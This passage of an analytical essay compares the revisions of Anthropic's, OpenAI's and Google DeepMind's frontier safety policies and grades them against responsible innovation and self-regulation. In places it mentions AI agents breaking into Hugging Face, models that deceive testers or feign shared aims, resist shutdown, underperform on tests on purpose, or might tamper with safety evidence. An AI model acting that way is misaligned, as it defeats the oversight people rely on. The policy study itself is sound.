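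OpenAI adopted the clause before it had rated any model High, so it was not rescuing a particular product. But it was fairly close to giving one that rating. In February 2025 it had warned that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and it first applied the High rating in July. The clause does have one practical merit, because outsiders can see what a rival has released more easily than what it is about to build.

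The same revision removed persuasion from the framework, and OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its other policies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in the third version of its framework, in September 2025. The two companies had much the same research available, which suggests that judgements about which harms belong in such a framework mattered at least as much as the evidence.

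Google DeepMind's revisions mostly made its policy more specific. The first version, from May 2024, left open which safeguards went with which threshold. The second, from February 2025, recommended a security level for each threshold and added an approach to models that might deliberately undermine human control. The third expanded the coverage of models that might resist correction or shutdown, and of risks from large-scale use inside the company. These changes make the policy more demanding and fill gaps that outsiders had pointed out. But they add more to the company's analysis than to its obligations, because it still presents the safeguards partly as recommendations to the whole industry.

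### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The incident gave OpenAI the strongest evidence any developer has had for revising its policy, because it exposed a danger that thresholds based on capability alone had missed, and OpenAI did not control the account of what happened.

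Even a well-justified revision may not make a policy stricter. A company that has just paused its training has a strong incentive to write restart conditions it can meet soon. To assess its old promise to halt, OpenAI would have to explain whether its partial pause on Astra honoured it. Without that explanation, new rules for Critical models would replace the promise before anyone had established whether OpenAI kept it.

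### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's general promise. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's main reason for revising its policy is a collective-action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

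The new version has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Both lists refer to the same four thresholds.

| What the AI system can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
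| Help expert-backed teams to make weapons far more destructive than Covid-19 | Extend the ASL-3 protections to more uses, and propose ways to detect such threats early | Show the same for well-resourced teams, probably with security near the fourth of RAND's five levels |
| Sabotage important work in a company that relies on it heavily | Describe its abilities, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | Show that it will not carry out such sabotage |
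| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Carry out the security, logging and testing projects described above | Show that neither leading states nor insiders, up to the chief executive, could misuse it, and that it has no dangerous goals of its own |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard continuously for the first and third thresholds, but does not guarantee this. It makes no such forecast for the second. For the fourth, it "broadly" expects to lead the industry, which would provide little assurance if the industry's standards were low. The plan therefore differs most from the recommendation where Anthropic considers the stakes highest.

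The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. The first, described above, applies if Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor. The second concerns competitors that have, or are close to having, a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate research. Anthropic will delay if it has strong evidence that all of them can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and its own protections are worse. If a competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay.

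The case that worries people most falls between the first two, when a rival is close behind and careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. The appendix makes sense as a defence against being undercut, but it would have constrained Anthropic very little in the market of 2026.

Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of document. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public, nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. It hopes that publishing the goals will force the company to prioritize work that competes with commercial projects.

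Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records how the company has assessed and revised its own goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of being able, by 1 January 2027, to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug-bounty programme combined. It had only moderate confidence of succeeding. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and marked the goal complete on 6 October. Anyone can compare the goal with the claimed result, but Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had been met. Another goal, to launch ambitious research projects on security, was much easier to meet because it did not require the projects to succeed. Anthropic counted it as achieved within six weeks and then replaced it with more detailed goals.

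The second new document is the Risk Report. Earlier system cards dealt mainly with single models at release. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must set out the threat models, evidence, safeguards and remaining risk for all its public models and any riskier internal ones, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make its own contribution small. If it relies heavily on that comparison to go ahead, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report only with the agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a role in choosing Anthropic's directors.

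### How version 3.0 fares

Anthropic cited evidence for the rewrite and reported both successes and failures, including the zone of ambiguity in its tests. It also said that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them easily, but rejected this because it thought doing so would betray the purpose of the policy. A company trying to move its goalposts quietly would have chosen the loose definitions. Two and a half years of experience showed that thresholds are hard to measure and that governments are slow. The evidence is weaker for the central claim, that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe, because this is a forecast about how rivals would behave.

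The timing of Anthropic's change to its AI research thresholds looks more like shifting goalposts. Version 2.2 of its policy had two such thresholds, the first for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but reported that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Fourteen days later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the higher one, for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic remarked that adding earlier thresholds might be sensible.

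The loss was smaller than these dates suggest. Crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to report what risks its models posed if they pursued goals of their own, and how it had reduced those risks. Anthropic was already writing such reports for its newest models without waiting for the threshold, and Risk Reports continue the practice. However, a failure to make the case can no longer stop a model.

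Outsiders had little chance to object. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give any advance notice. It could easily improve this by requiring, say, 90 days' public notice before any loosening takes effect, which would give staff, customers and governments time to object without delaying urgent tightening.

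### The right to revise

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic since writing his 2024 primer, defended version 3.0 by arguing that Anthropic had always said it might revise the policy and that the unilateral promises had been a mistake. This was fairly consistent with the primer, which already included an escape clause for competition. Version 3.0 has close counterparts to some of the duties attached to that clause, such as admitting the absolute risk and describing what Anthropic has done to press for regulation.

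Critics reply that Anthropic led readers to rely on an unconditional promise. They were still making this charge eight months later, when Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduced a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, including that version 3.0 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Version 3.0 itself supports the critics' reading of the old promise, since it describes the earlier policy as a commitment to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The footnote about rivals had qualified that commitment, but few readers base their understanding of a promise on a footnote, and Anthropic evidently didn't do so when it described the earlier policy.

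People probably acted on the promise to pause, too. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, so that those companies will copy it. If the promise to pause was one of those practices, Anthropic gained staff and influence from it before withdrawing it.

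Karnofsky's first argument also proves too much. If Anthropic had the right to revise any part of the policy at any time, the policy never bound the company, which should not have presented it as a commitment. If that right had limits, they surely protected the promise to pause. One could defend a middle position, in which Anthropic may change its promises if it gives notice and reasons, and it did give very full reasons in February.

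His second argument is stronger. A promise to stop alone could well be a bad one if stopping handed the lead to a less careful company, and a company that discovers this ought to say so before it has to keep the promise, as Anthropic broadly did. But the old promise also served to show rivals and governments that at least one developer would make a sacrifice. A promise that depends on rivals can't do that, since each company can wait for the others. Whether the mistake was making the promise or expecting too much from it depends partly on how rivals would have responded to a pause, and nobody has tried one under the policy.

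Amodei answered Calvin with a list of his own, which included delaying the Mythos model, strict filters on biology and support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices involved considerable sacrifice, though he thinks other considerations compelled several of them. The Straits Times reported that by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. This is good evidence that the company will hold back models without a rule requiring it to, but weaker evidence of what it would do under its next chief executive or in a year when restraint would require more sacrifice. Amodei seems to accept this, since he says Anthropic hopes to formalise the latest steps over time.

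### Four more versions in 2026

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months. Two of the revisions, 3.1 and 3.4, rewrote the threshold for AI research. Version 3.0 had defined it as compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace at which AI improves. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic chose the second meaning, which is more demanding because, in the earlier example, a company had to triple its algorithmic progress to double its overall pace. Anthropic wrote on its update page that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to better reflect what it had meant.

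Version 3.4, of 8 July, addressed a harder case, in which AI dramatically speeds up research but the overall rate of progress stays flat because something else, such as a shortage of computing power, slows it down. Anthropic decided that this would not count, since the trend would give no reason to expect runaway improvement. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement. But it also made the threshold harder to reach, a week before the date by which METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed it.

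Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold anyway, which it would hardly have done if it had changed the threshold to avoid meeting it. But by then, meeting the threshold no longer obliged Anthropic to pause, so an honest announcement had much milder consequences for the company than it would have had under version 2.2.

The other changes were mixed. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, which helps people who might object. Version 3.4 reduced scrutiny within the company by limiting the fully unredacted reports to a group of at least 200 employees, when previously all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to them. Anthropic was growing and some of the information had become very sensitive, but staff are best placed to notice if the public version misleads, and fewer of them can now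 check. Version 3.3 reworded the threshold for novel weapons to match the threat better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the policy changes, including both altered thresholds, so readers can at least see that the thresholds had changed since the February report.

### Asking what an earlier self would have required

Under one proposal for retroactive commitments, a developer imagines the if-then commitment it would have written several years ago, before there was so much money at stake, and then follows it. Someone writing in 2020 might have promised to halt development if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done those things in tests, or come close. Under this proposal, developers should therefore pause until AI safety researchers agree on which safeguards are needed and the companies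 have put them in place. They should pause even if they can dispute whether a model really met the condition, because the commitment applies to systems that look potentially dangerous.

Asking what one's earlier self would have thought is appealing because that imagined author had no product to sell. It also helps people notice how they have got used to each new ability, since behaviour that would have alarmed almost anyone in 2020 can pass in 2026 as a known quirk.

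But developers also knew less in the past. In 2023 Anthropic thought autonomous replication at a fairly modest level should trigger ASL-3, and a year later concluded that this was wrong. A developer that acted on every old fear would have spent effort on that one. The imagined commitment is also too easy to choose with hindsight, since a critic can pick conditions that models have already met, and a company can just as easily imagine that it would once have set looser ones. A pause that lasts until researchers agree might also never end.

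Frontier safety policies partly remove the need to imagine what a company would have decided earlier, because the earlier versions are written down. Version 2.2 is fairly clear about what Anthropic would have had to do in November 2026. It contained a threshold similar to the one Anthropic announced it had met, and a promise not to train or deploy such models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would therefore have had to finish defining and implementing the safeguards for that level, or stop before building the models it expected to cross the threshold. Under version 3.4, it chose a 14-day waiting period and a delayed training run.

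This comparison shows how much the rule changed, but it doesn't prove that the old rule was better. Anthropic would answer that a rule it could not meet alone was never going to be useful. If every developer published such a comparison with each revision, with what the old text would now require and the reasons for the change, readers would not have to reconstruct the old promise themselves. The table applies the five tests to each revision and shows which tests matter most.

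| Change | Tests that weigh most | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Grading and evidence: it reported its own lapses, then relaxed several of the rules concerned | Mostly learning |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Timing and grading: it gave up a promise seven weeks before that promise would have required work, and left this off its update page | Mixed, and poorly announced |
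| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Timing, direction and evidence: looser, eight days before it applied, for reasons available earlier | The clearest case of shifting goalposts |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Direction: a rival's release can lower its safeguards, under stated conditions | Loosened in advance and in the open |
| Google DeepMind's second and third versions, 2025 | Direction: more thresholds and clearer safeguards, still partly dependent on other companies | Learning, with little added obligation |
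| OpenAI's rewrite after the Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Evidence: a real incident that outsiders also investigated | A sound reason to revise; the verdict depends on how strict the new rules are |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Grading, direction and objection: a candid review, more disclosure, no general promise to pause, no required notice | Learning about what it could deliver, and a broken promise to those who relied on it |
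| Anthropic 3.1 and 3.4, April and July 2026 | Timing and direction: a higher bar for AI research as its models approached it | Plausible clarification at a convenient time |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Objection: new powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Learning |

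## How do the policies measure up to responsible innovation's four dimensions?

Comparing a policy with its earlier versions shows whether it has become looser or stricter, but not what every version has left out. Finding those omissions requires an outside standard, such as responsible innovation's four dimensions: anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness. This standard is demanding for a company. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, designed it for Britain's public research funders and the scientists they support, though they argued that it applies more widely.

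The dimensions grew out of questions that people kept raising in public debates about new technologies. Some concern the products of research, some the way researchers go about it, and some its purpose. Sorted by dimension, the main ones are roughly these:

- Anticipation: What if things turn out differently? Which effects are known, which are only possible, and what might nobody ever know?
- Inclusion: Who is taking part, and who is in control?
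- Reflexivity: Why are the researchers doing this, who will gain from it, and what are the alternatives? How do they know they are right?
- Responsiveness: Can the work change course if the answers are unwelcome? Who will take responsibility if it goes wrong?

An ordinary risk assessment covers the known effects and little else on this list. The questions about purpose are the most unusual. Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues stress in their chapter *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* that researchers must reflect on the purposes of science as well as its products.

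### The balloon that never flew

Stilgoe and colleagues developed the framework partly through their work on SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). This British project aimed to find out whether reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, as particles from large volcanic eruptions do. Its engineers wanted to test a delivery system by pumping a little water through a hose held up by a balloon one kilometre above the ground. The water was harmless, but this would have been one of the first outdoor tests of climate engineering equipment, and environmental groups objected to where it might lead.

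The research councils that funded SPICE made the trial pass a stage-gate, a checkpoint where reviewers decide whether work may continue. In June 2011, an independent panel chaired by Macnaghten judged the plan against five criteria. The panel was satisfied that the team had dealt with the physical risks and complied with the regulations. It wanted more work on the other three criteria: explaining the trial and its purpose clearly, describing where the technology might lead and how anyone would keep that under review, and finding out what the public and other interested groups thought.

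The councils postponed the trial that September. In May 2012 the scientists cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application for the delivery system made by people connected with the project. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

SPICE is a fair example of meeting the four dimensions. The team had to consider what might happen if someone used the technology, as well as the trial's immediate risks, such as the hose falling on a field. People outside the project had a say before the launch, the scientists had to explain the purpose of the work, and the funders could withhold the money. The example is somewhat flattering, though, because the people who designed the framework helped run the process. The panel also had not set out to look for the patent that did much to end the trial.

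This section compares three company policies with responsible innovation's four dimensions: version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in May, when it published a separate framework for its legal duties. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but still applied it to Astra in September.

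### Anticipation: a list of harms

In a passage that METR reproduces, Google DeepMind describes setting its thresholds by "identifying and analyzing the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. It then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one of those paths. Guston refused to treat "foresee" as a synonym for "anticipate", and this method shows why he cared about the difference, because it works backwards from harms that the company can already picture.

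OpenAI's method is similar, but it tracks an ability only if the company can trace a plausible route to severe harm, measure the ability, and show that the harm would be new and either immediate or irremediable. Severe harm means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Collingridge would probably have approved of the concern with irremediable harm, since it reserves the strictest rules for mistakes that nobody can correct. But these criteria are likely to exclude harms that build up slowly, such as a population's growing dependence on chatbots for advice, however probable they are. As a modest form of exploration, OpenAI also keeps a second list of abilities that it is studying but cannot yet track properly, including deliberate underperformance on tests.

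Anthropic promises to publish its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, so outsiders can at least challenge the selection. It comes closest to exploring several futures in its appendix on competitors, where it decides in advance what it would do in three situations, depending on its rivals' models and safeguards. This is scenario planning, but it omits the case in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic does no similar exercise for the societies that will use its models or for how the technology itself might develop.

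The policies are therefore anticipatory in a narrow sense. They devote more attention to what could go wrong than most industries do before an accident, but all rest on the assumption that increasingly capable models will arrive and be widely used.

### Inclusion: whom the companies have to consult

Stilgoe and colleagues take three measures of a good consultation from earlier work on public dialogue: how early it starts, how diverse its participants are, and how serious and sustained the discussion is.

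Anthropic's outside reviews do well on seriousness. Reviewers see the Risk Report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require, and they may publish their disagreements, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. They may not have a financial interest in the company, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. They also judge whether the published version reasonably balances Anthropic's interests against society's interest in openness.

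The reviews do less well on diversity and timing. Reviewers need significant experience of testing AI models for dangerous abilities, so they mostly come from the same small field as the people they are reviewing. They receive a report after executives have approved it and within a week of the board receiving it, although Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. They also do not help choose the thresholds.

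An outside review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the threshold for AI research or the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this threshold as a "very high bar". Anthropic's November announcement may not have triggered the rule, because it did not name a model that had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction outside its framework. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will assess the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All four specialise in testing AI models or studying how they work inside, and they work on site under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI also publishes reports on each model's abilities and safeguards, but The Decoder noted in 2025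 that the company planned to release them alongside the model, which is too late for the public to object before the launch.

None of the three policies requires its company to consult the public or the groups that a mistake would hurt most. The companies promised at Seoul to include input from trusted actors, and they have turned mostly to technical experts for it. SPICE would have failed its stage-gate if it had consulted mostly technical experts, because the panel, which already included experts, asked the team to find out what other people thought.

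### Reflexivity: whether to build it at all

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens with the company's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and presents safe development of highly capable systems as the way to pursue it. The rest of the document is about safety and doesn't ask whether anyone needs these systems. Google DeepMind defines a threshold by what a model could do if nobody took any precautions, a definition that also leaves out whether anyone needs the model.

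Anthropic goes further than either. In each Risk Report it has to explain whether corresponding benefits justify the risks it has identified, and why. If it goes ahead partly because rivals impose similar risks anyway, it also has to set out "the benefits, if any" of pushing the frontier forward, wording that allows for there being none. The clause is the only one in the three texts that comes close to addressing why the company is doing this.

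Anthropic is also the most open about the limits of its own knowledge, which is the other half of reflexivity. It admits that it can't specify in advance which tests or protections a later model will need. It also admits that outside review of this kind has no established procedures, so it is treating such review as an experiment. It warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they might tamper with the evidence.

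Still, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer answer the question about benefits, and they seem unlikely to say that a product that pays for the rest of the company's work has none. Anthropic also does not have to say what alternatives it considered, such as building less capable models for particular scientific uses. In SPICE, by contrast, a panel could send the scientists' answers back.

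Executives sometimes go further in public statements than in their policies. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI declared that it would be better to forgo superintelligent AI than to risk losing control of humanity's future, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. It proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and wanted developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new level, starting with proof that people can monitor a system's behaviour well enough. The statement is reflexive in a way that the Preparedness Framework is not. But OpenAI was appealing to the whole industry, its proposed limits would rise as safety improved, and it asked how much smarter than people AI could become before threatening human control without asking who needs such a system. Nobody can hold the company to the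 statement until its policy includes a similar commitment and makes somebody responsible for acting on it.

### Responsiveness: who can stop a model, and why

Executives at all three companies can stop a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and they normally tell the board and the Trust only afterwards. At OpenAI, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decisions. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must judge the safety case adequate before release, and the company aims to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to the public.

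Under these policies, nobody outside the companies can block their decisions. Anthropic's reviewers may recommend ways to reduce risk, but the company doesn't promise to follow their recommendations. Its staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, with quarterly summaries going to the board, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep them quiet about safety. But the reporting channel covers only breaches of the policy as written, so an employee who thinks the rules themselves are too weak can't use it to say so.

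Stilgoe and colleagues want a responsive organisation both to react to events and to answer to people. The companies have become quite good at reacting. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra had added urgency to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company was responding to a real failure with protections for each stage of a model's life, starting with isolated environments during research.

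The policies are much weaker at answering to people, because their grounds for stopping all concern severe harm and whether the safeguards are adequate. If a model passed every test but most people in the countries where it was on sale would still rather not have it, none of the three documents would give the company a reason to hesitate. The SPICE panel, by contrast, delayed a trial that it already considered safe.

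### What the risk graders measure

Several groups have graded the companies' policies as risk management, not against responsible innovation's four dimensions. The simplest assessment, METR's table of common elements, records only whether each element is present. All twelve policies in its December 2025 edition contain accountability measures and a plan for updating the policy, but only seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. A tick for accountability can mean an internal committee or an outside auditor, so the counts are a poor measure of quality.

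*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored the quality of the same twelve policies against 65 criteria based on how safety-critical industries manage risk. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs its risks. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 per cent. Almost all the policies lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a capability threshold for pausing development, and a systematic search for unknown risks.

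The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, asks a panel of experts to grade the companies themselves. In its late 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from the advanced AI it was trying to build. The grade for these plans is the closest any of these exercises comes to assessing reflexivity.

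The risk graders' criteria overlap with responsible innovation only on the search for unknown risks, which is part of anticipation, so a policy can easily do well on one test and badly on the other. Imagine a company that announces that its models may not add more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a disaster that kills a thousand people. It tests every month, pays independent auditors and halts automatically if it exceeds the limit. SaferAI's graders would probably give it the best score yet. But if three executives chose the limit by themselves, the company would still fail on inclusion, and it might never have considered what the models were for. In a real case, the panel reviewing SPICE passed it on risk and regulation but held it up on everything else.

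Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did worse on one test and better on the other, which a single overall grade would have hidden. It dropped its general promise to pause, which widened one of the three gaps that Stelling and colleagues considered most serious. It also introduced Risk Reports, which made the policy more reflexive.

### Is the yardstick at fault?

A company could object that responsible innovation is the wrong test. The objection appears in a sympathetic source, *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), from Arizona State University's Future of Being Human initiative. Andrew Maynard, the initiative's director, reviewed and edited the report, but according to its title page an OpenAI research tool prepared it, so it is better treated as an argument than as evidence.

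The argument is set in the world of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves while companies and governments race for the lead. Responsible innovation assumes that people have time to think, are willing to share what they know and can deliberate together, and none of these conditions would hold in that world. Maynard's report finds early signs of this, such as companies cutting their ethics teams and the industry ignoring a 2023 open letter that called for a pause. It concludes that responsible innovation is insufficient on its own, though not obsolete.

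Speed, secrecy and rivalry excuse different failures. One way to tell which excuse applies is to ask whether the company could have met the standard without losing time, revealing a secret or falling behind a competitor.

Companies can reasonably say they lack time to consult widely about individual models, but that excuse is weak for decisions about thresholds. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after its first public warning, which left too little time for a process like SPICE's. Anthropic, however, had about 29 months between its first policy and version 3.0, and the whole SPICE episode, from the panel's meeting to the cancellation, took eleven months. Anthropic could have asked a much wider group which dangers deserved a threshold while its engineers carried on with their work.

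The need for secrecy justifies redacting test results that would help an attacker or a rival, but not leaving out a company's reasons for building something, which aren't a trade secret. It also doesn't explain why the policies contain so few scenarios. Writing a second or third account of how AI might develop would take a small team a few weeks and reveal nothing confidential.

Competition is the strongest excuse for the policies' shortcomings, and it applies mainly to responsiveness. The SPICE scientists could cancel their trial without losing much, because they had no customers, the rest of their research continued, and nobody else was about to run the same trial. A company that gave outsiders a veto over its models would give an advantage to every competitor that didn't. But competition doesn't prevent a company from widening the grounds on which its own executives may halt work, or from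 replying publicly to each of its reviewers' recommendations.

Frontier safety policies should address the question of purpose, because AI companies have so far largely decided for themselves whether to proceed, and these are the documents in which they explain that decision. One could object that a safety policy is like an airline's maintenance manual, which nobody faults for not discussing whether people should fly. But regulators and laws decide such matters for airlines. Anthropic accepted that the question belongs in these documents when it put a risk-benefit determination into its own policy.

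The four dimensions are themselves an imperfect test because they don't measure how bad a harm would be or how well a safeguard works. A developer that prevented an engineered pandemic without consulting anyone would have done better than one that consulted everyone and failed to prevent it. A failure on one dimension is evidence that the company kept a particular decision to itself, in most cases when it had the time and freedom to share it, but it is not evidence that the policy is unsafe. The risk graders' scores are therefore still necessary.

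| Dimension | Evidence in the texts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Google DeepMind works back from foreseeable harms; OpenAI filters out slow ones; Anthropic explores several futures only for its competitors | Partial pass. More scenarios would cost little, so the policies are at fault |
| Inclusion | Technical experts get serious access, usually late; no duty to consult the public | Fail. Speed excuses it for single releases but not for the choice of thresholds |
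| Reflexivity | Anthropic has to justify its risks by benefits and admits the limits of its knowledge; OpenAI takes its mission as given; Google DeepMind considers only what a model could do | Partial pass for Anthropic, fail for the other two, with no good excuse |
| Responsiveness | Executives can stop a model, but only over severe harm; no outsider can | Pass on reacting to danger, fail on answering to other people. Rivalry excuses the lack of an outside veto, but not the narrow grounds |

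## Should developers or regulators set the thresholds?

Companies wrote the first capability thresholds when no law required them. By late 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws on frontier AI, and Anthropic's chief executive was asking Congress to let a government agency set thresholds for the whole industry. Nearly all of these laws still let each developer set its own thresholds.

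### The case for developers

Developers know about a model months before almost anyone else. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, according to Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduced. In between, a few partners used the models to strengthen their cyber defences. An agency with no right to test the models would have depended on what Anthropic and its partners chose to tell it.

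A developer can also act within days. OpenAI restricted its own work on Astra more than three weeks before it finished deciding that the model was Critical. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The comparison suits legislatures better than officials who already have a power they can use. That same month, export-control restrictions made Anthropic cut off access to two of its models on 12 June, and the government lifted them on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

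The argument that has held up best is that companies need to experiment. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared if-then commitments to a start-up's first rough product. He thought research alone might take decades to produce mature methods of managing AI risk, so he wanted companies to try imperfect rules, notice the problems and revise. He advised critics to worry less about missing rigour and more about how often companies revised their policies and whether they settled the questions they had listed as open. Policymakers could encourage this process instead of fixing detailed rules too early. California's law partly supports his argument, because it requires the kind of document that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already publishing.

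Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that numerical thresholds in statutes go out of date. Several laws and bills apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers then began building reasoning models, which get much of their ability from a later stage of training, and many of these thresholds would have missed them. A fixed threshold also starts to cover smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. Ball would therefore regulate companies instead of models. His criticism applies less to capability thresholds, because helping a novice make a pathogen will be as dangerous in 2030 as it is now, however little computation it takes.

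### The conflict of interest

A company that sets its own thresholds chooses the dangers, the tests and the verdict. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, ranging from court oversight of sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Rost rated each of them on six conditions for legitimate authority taken from political theory. The voluntary commitments did worst and failed on four:

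- legitimacy, which requires public reasons that the people affected could accept;
- accountability to an independent body that can impose consequences;
- non-domination, meaning that affected people can contest a decision;
- resilience if one institution breaks down.

Rost's main example is Anthropic's revision of May 2025, which narrowed its protection against insiders. No outside body could object, demand reasons or impose a penalty. Publishing more information would not have solved this, because Anthropic would also have interpreted it. Rost made all the ratings alone and warns that another analyst might rate differently. Some of the evidence is also out of date. In April, Rost described self-reporting as the only form of accountability. METR has since spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, but it could not impose a consequence either.

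Developers can face this conflict even when they act in good faith. In the cost illustration, restricting a model cost 10 and the harm cost 200, so restriction was worthwhile if the harm was more than 5 per cent likely. Suppose the developer bears the whole cost of restriction but only a tenth of the harm, since most of the victims would be strangers. The harm then costs the developer 20, and restriction is worthwhile for the developer only if the harm is more than 50 per cent likely. Conscientious executives will try to correct for this, but they must do so while interpreting ambiguous tests, and they and their colleagues own shares that gain if the model is not restricted.

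Regulators have a bias in the other direction, because the public blames an agency for a disaster it allowed but rarely notices the benefits of a product it blocked. An official who felt the whole harm but only a tenth of the lost benefits would restrict the model once the harm was 0.5 per cent likely. Restricting a model at that threshold is the official's worst mistake, and its expected net loss is only 9, compared with about 90 when a developer releases a model that is almost 50 per cent likely to cause the harm. Ten of the official's worst mistakes would do about as much damage as one of the developer's, so over-cautious regulation could still do more damage in total if dangerous models are rare.

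The size of the developer's bias depends partly on liability. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has more reason to prevent it, though no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions.

### What the laws require

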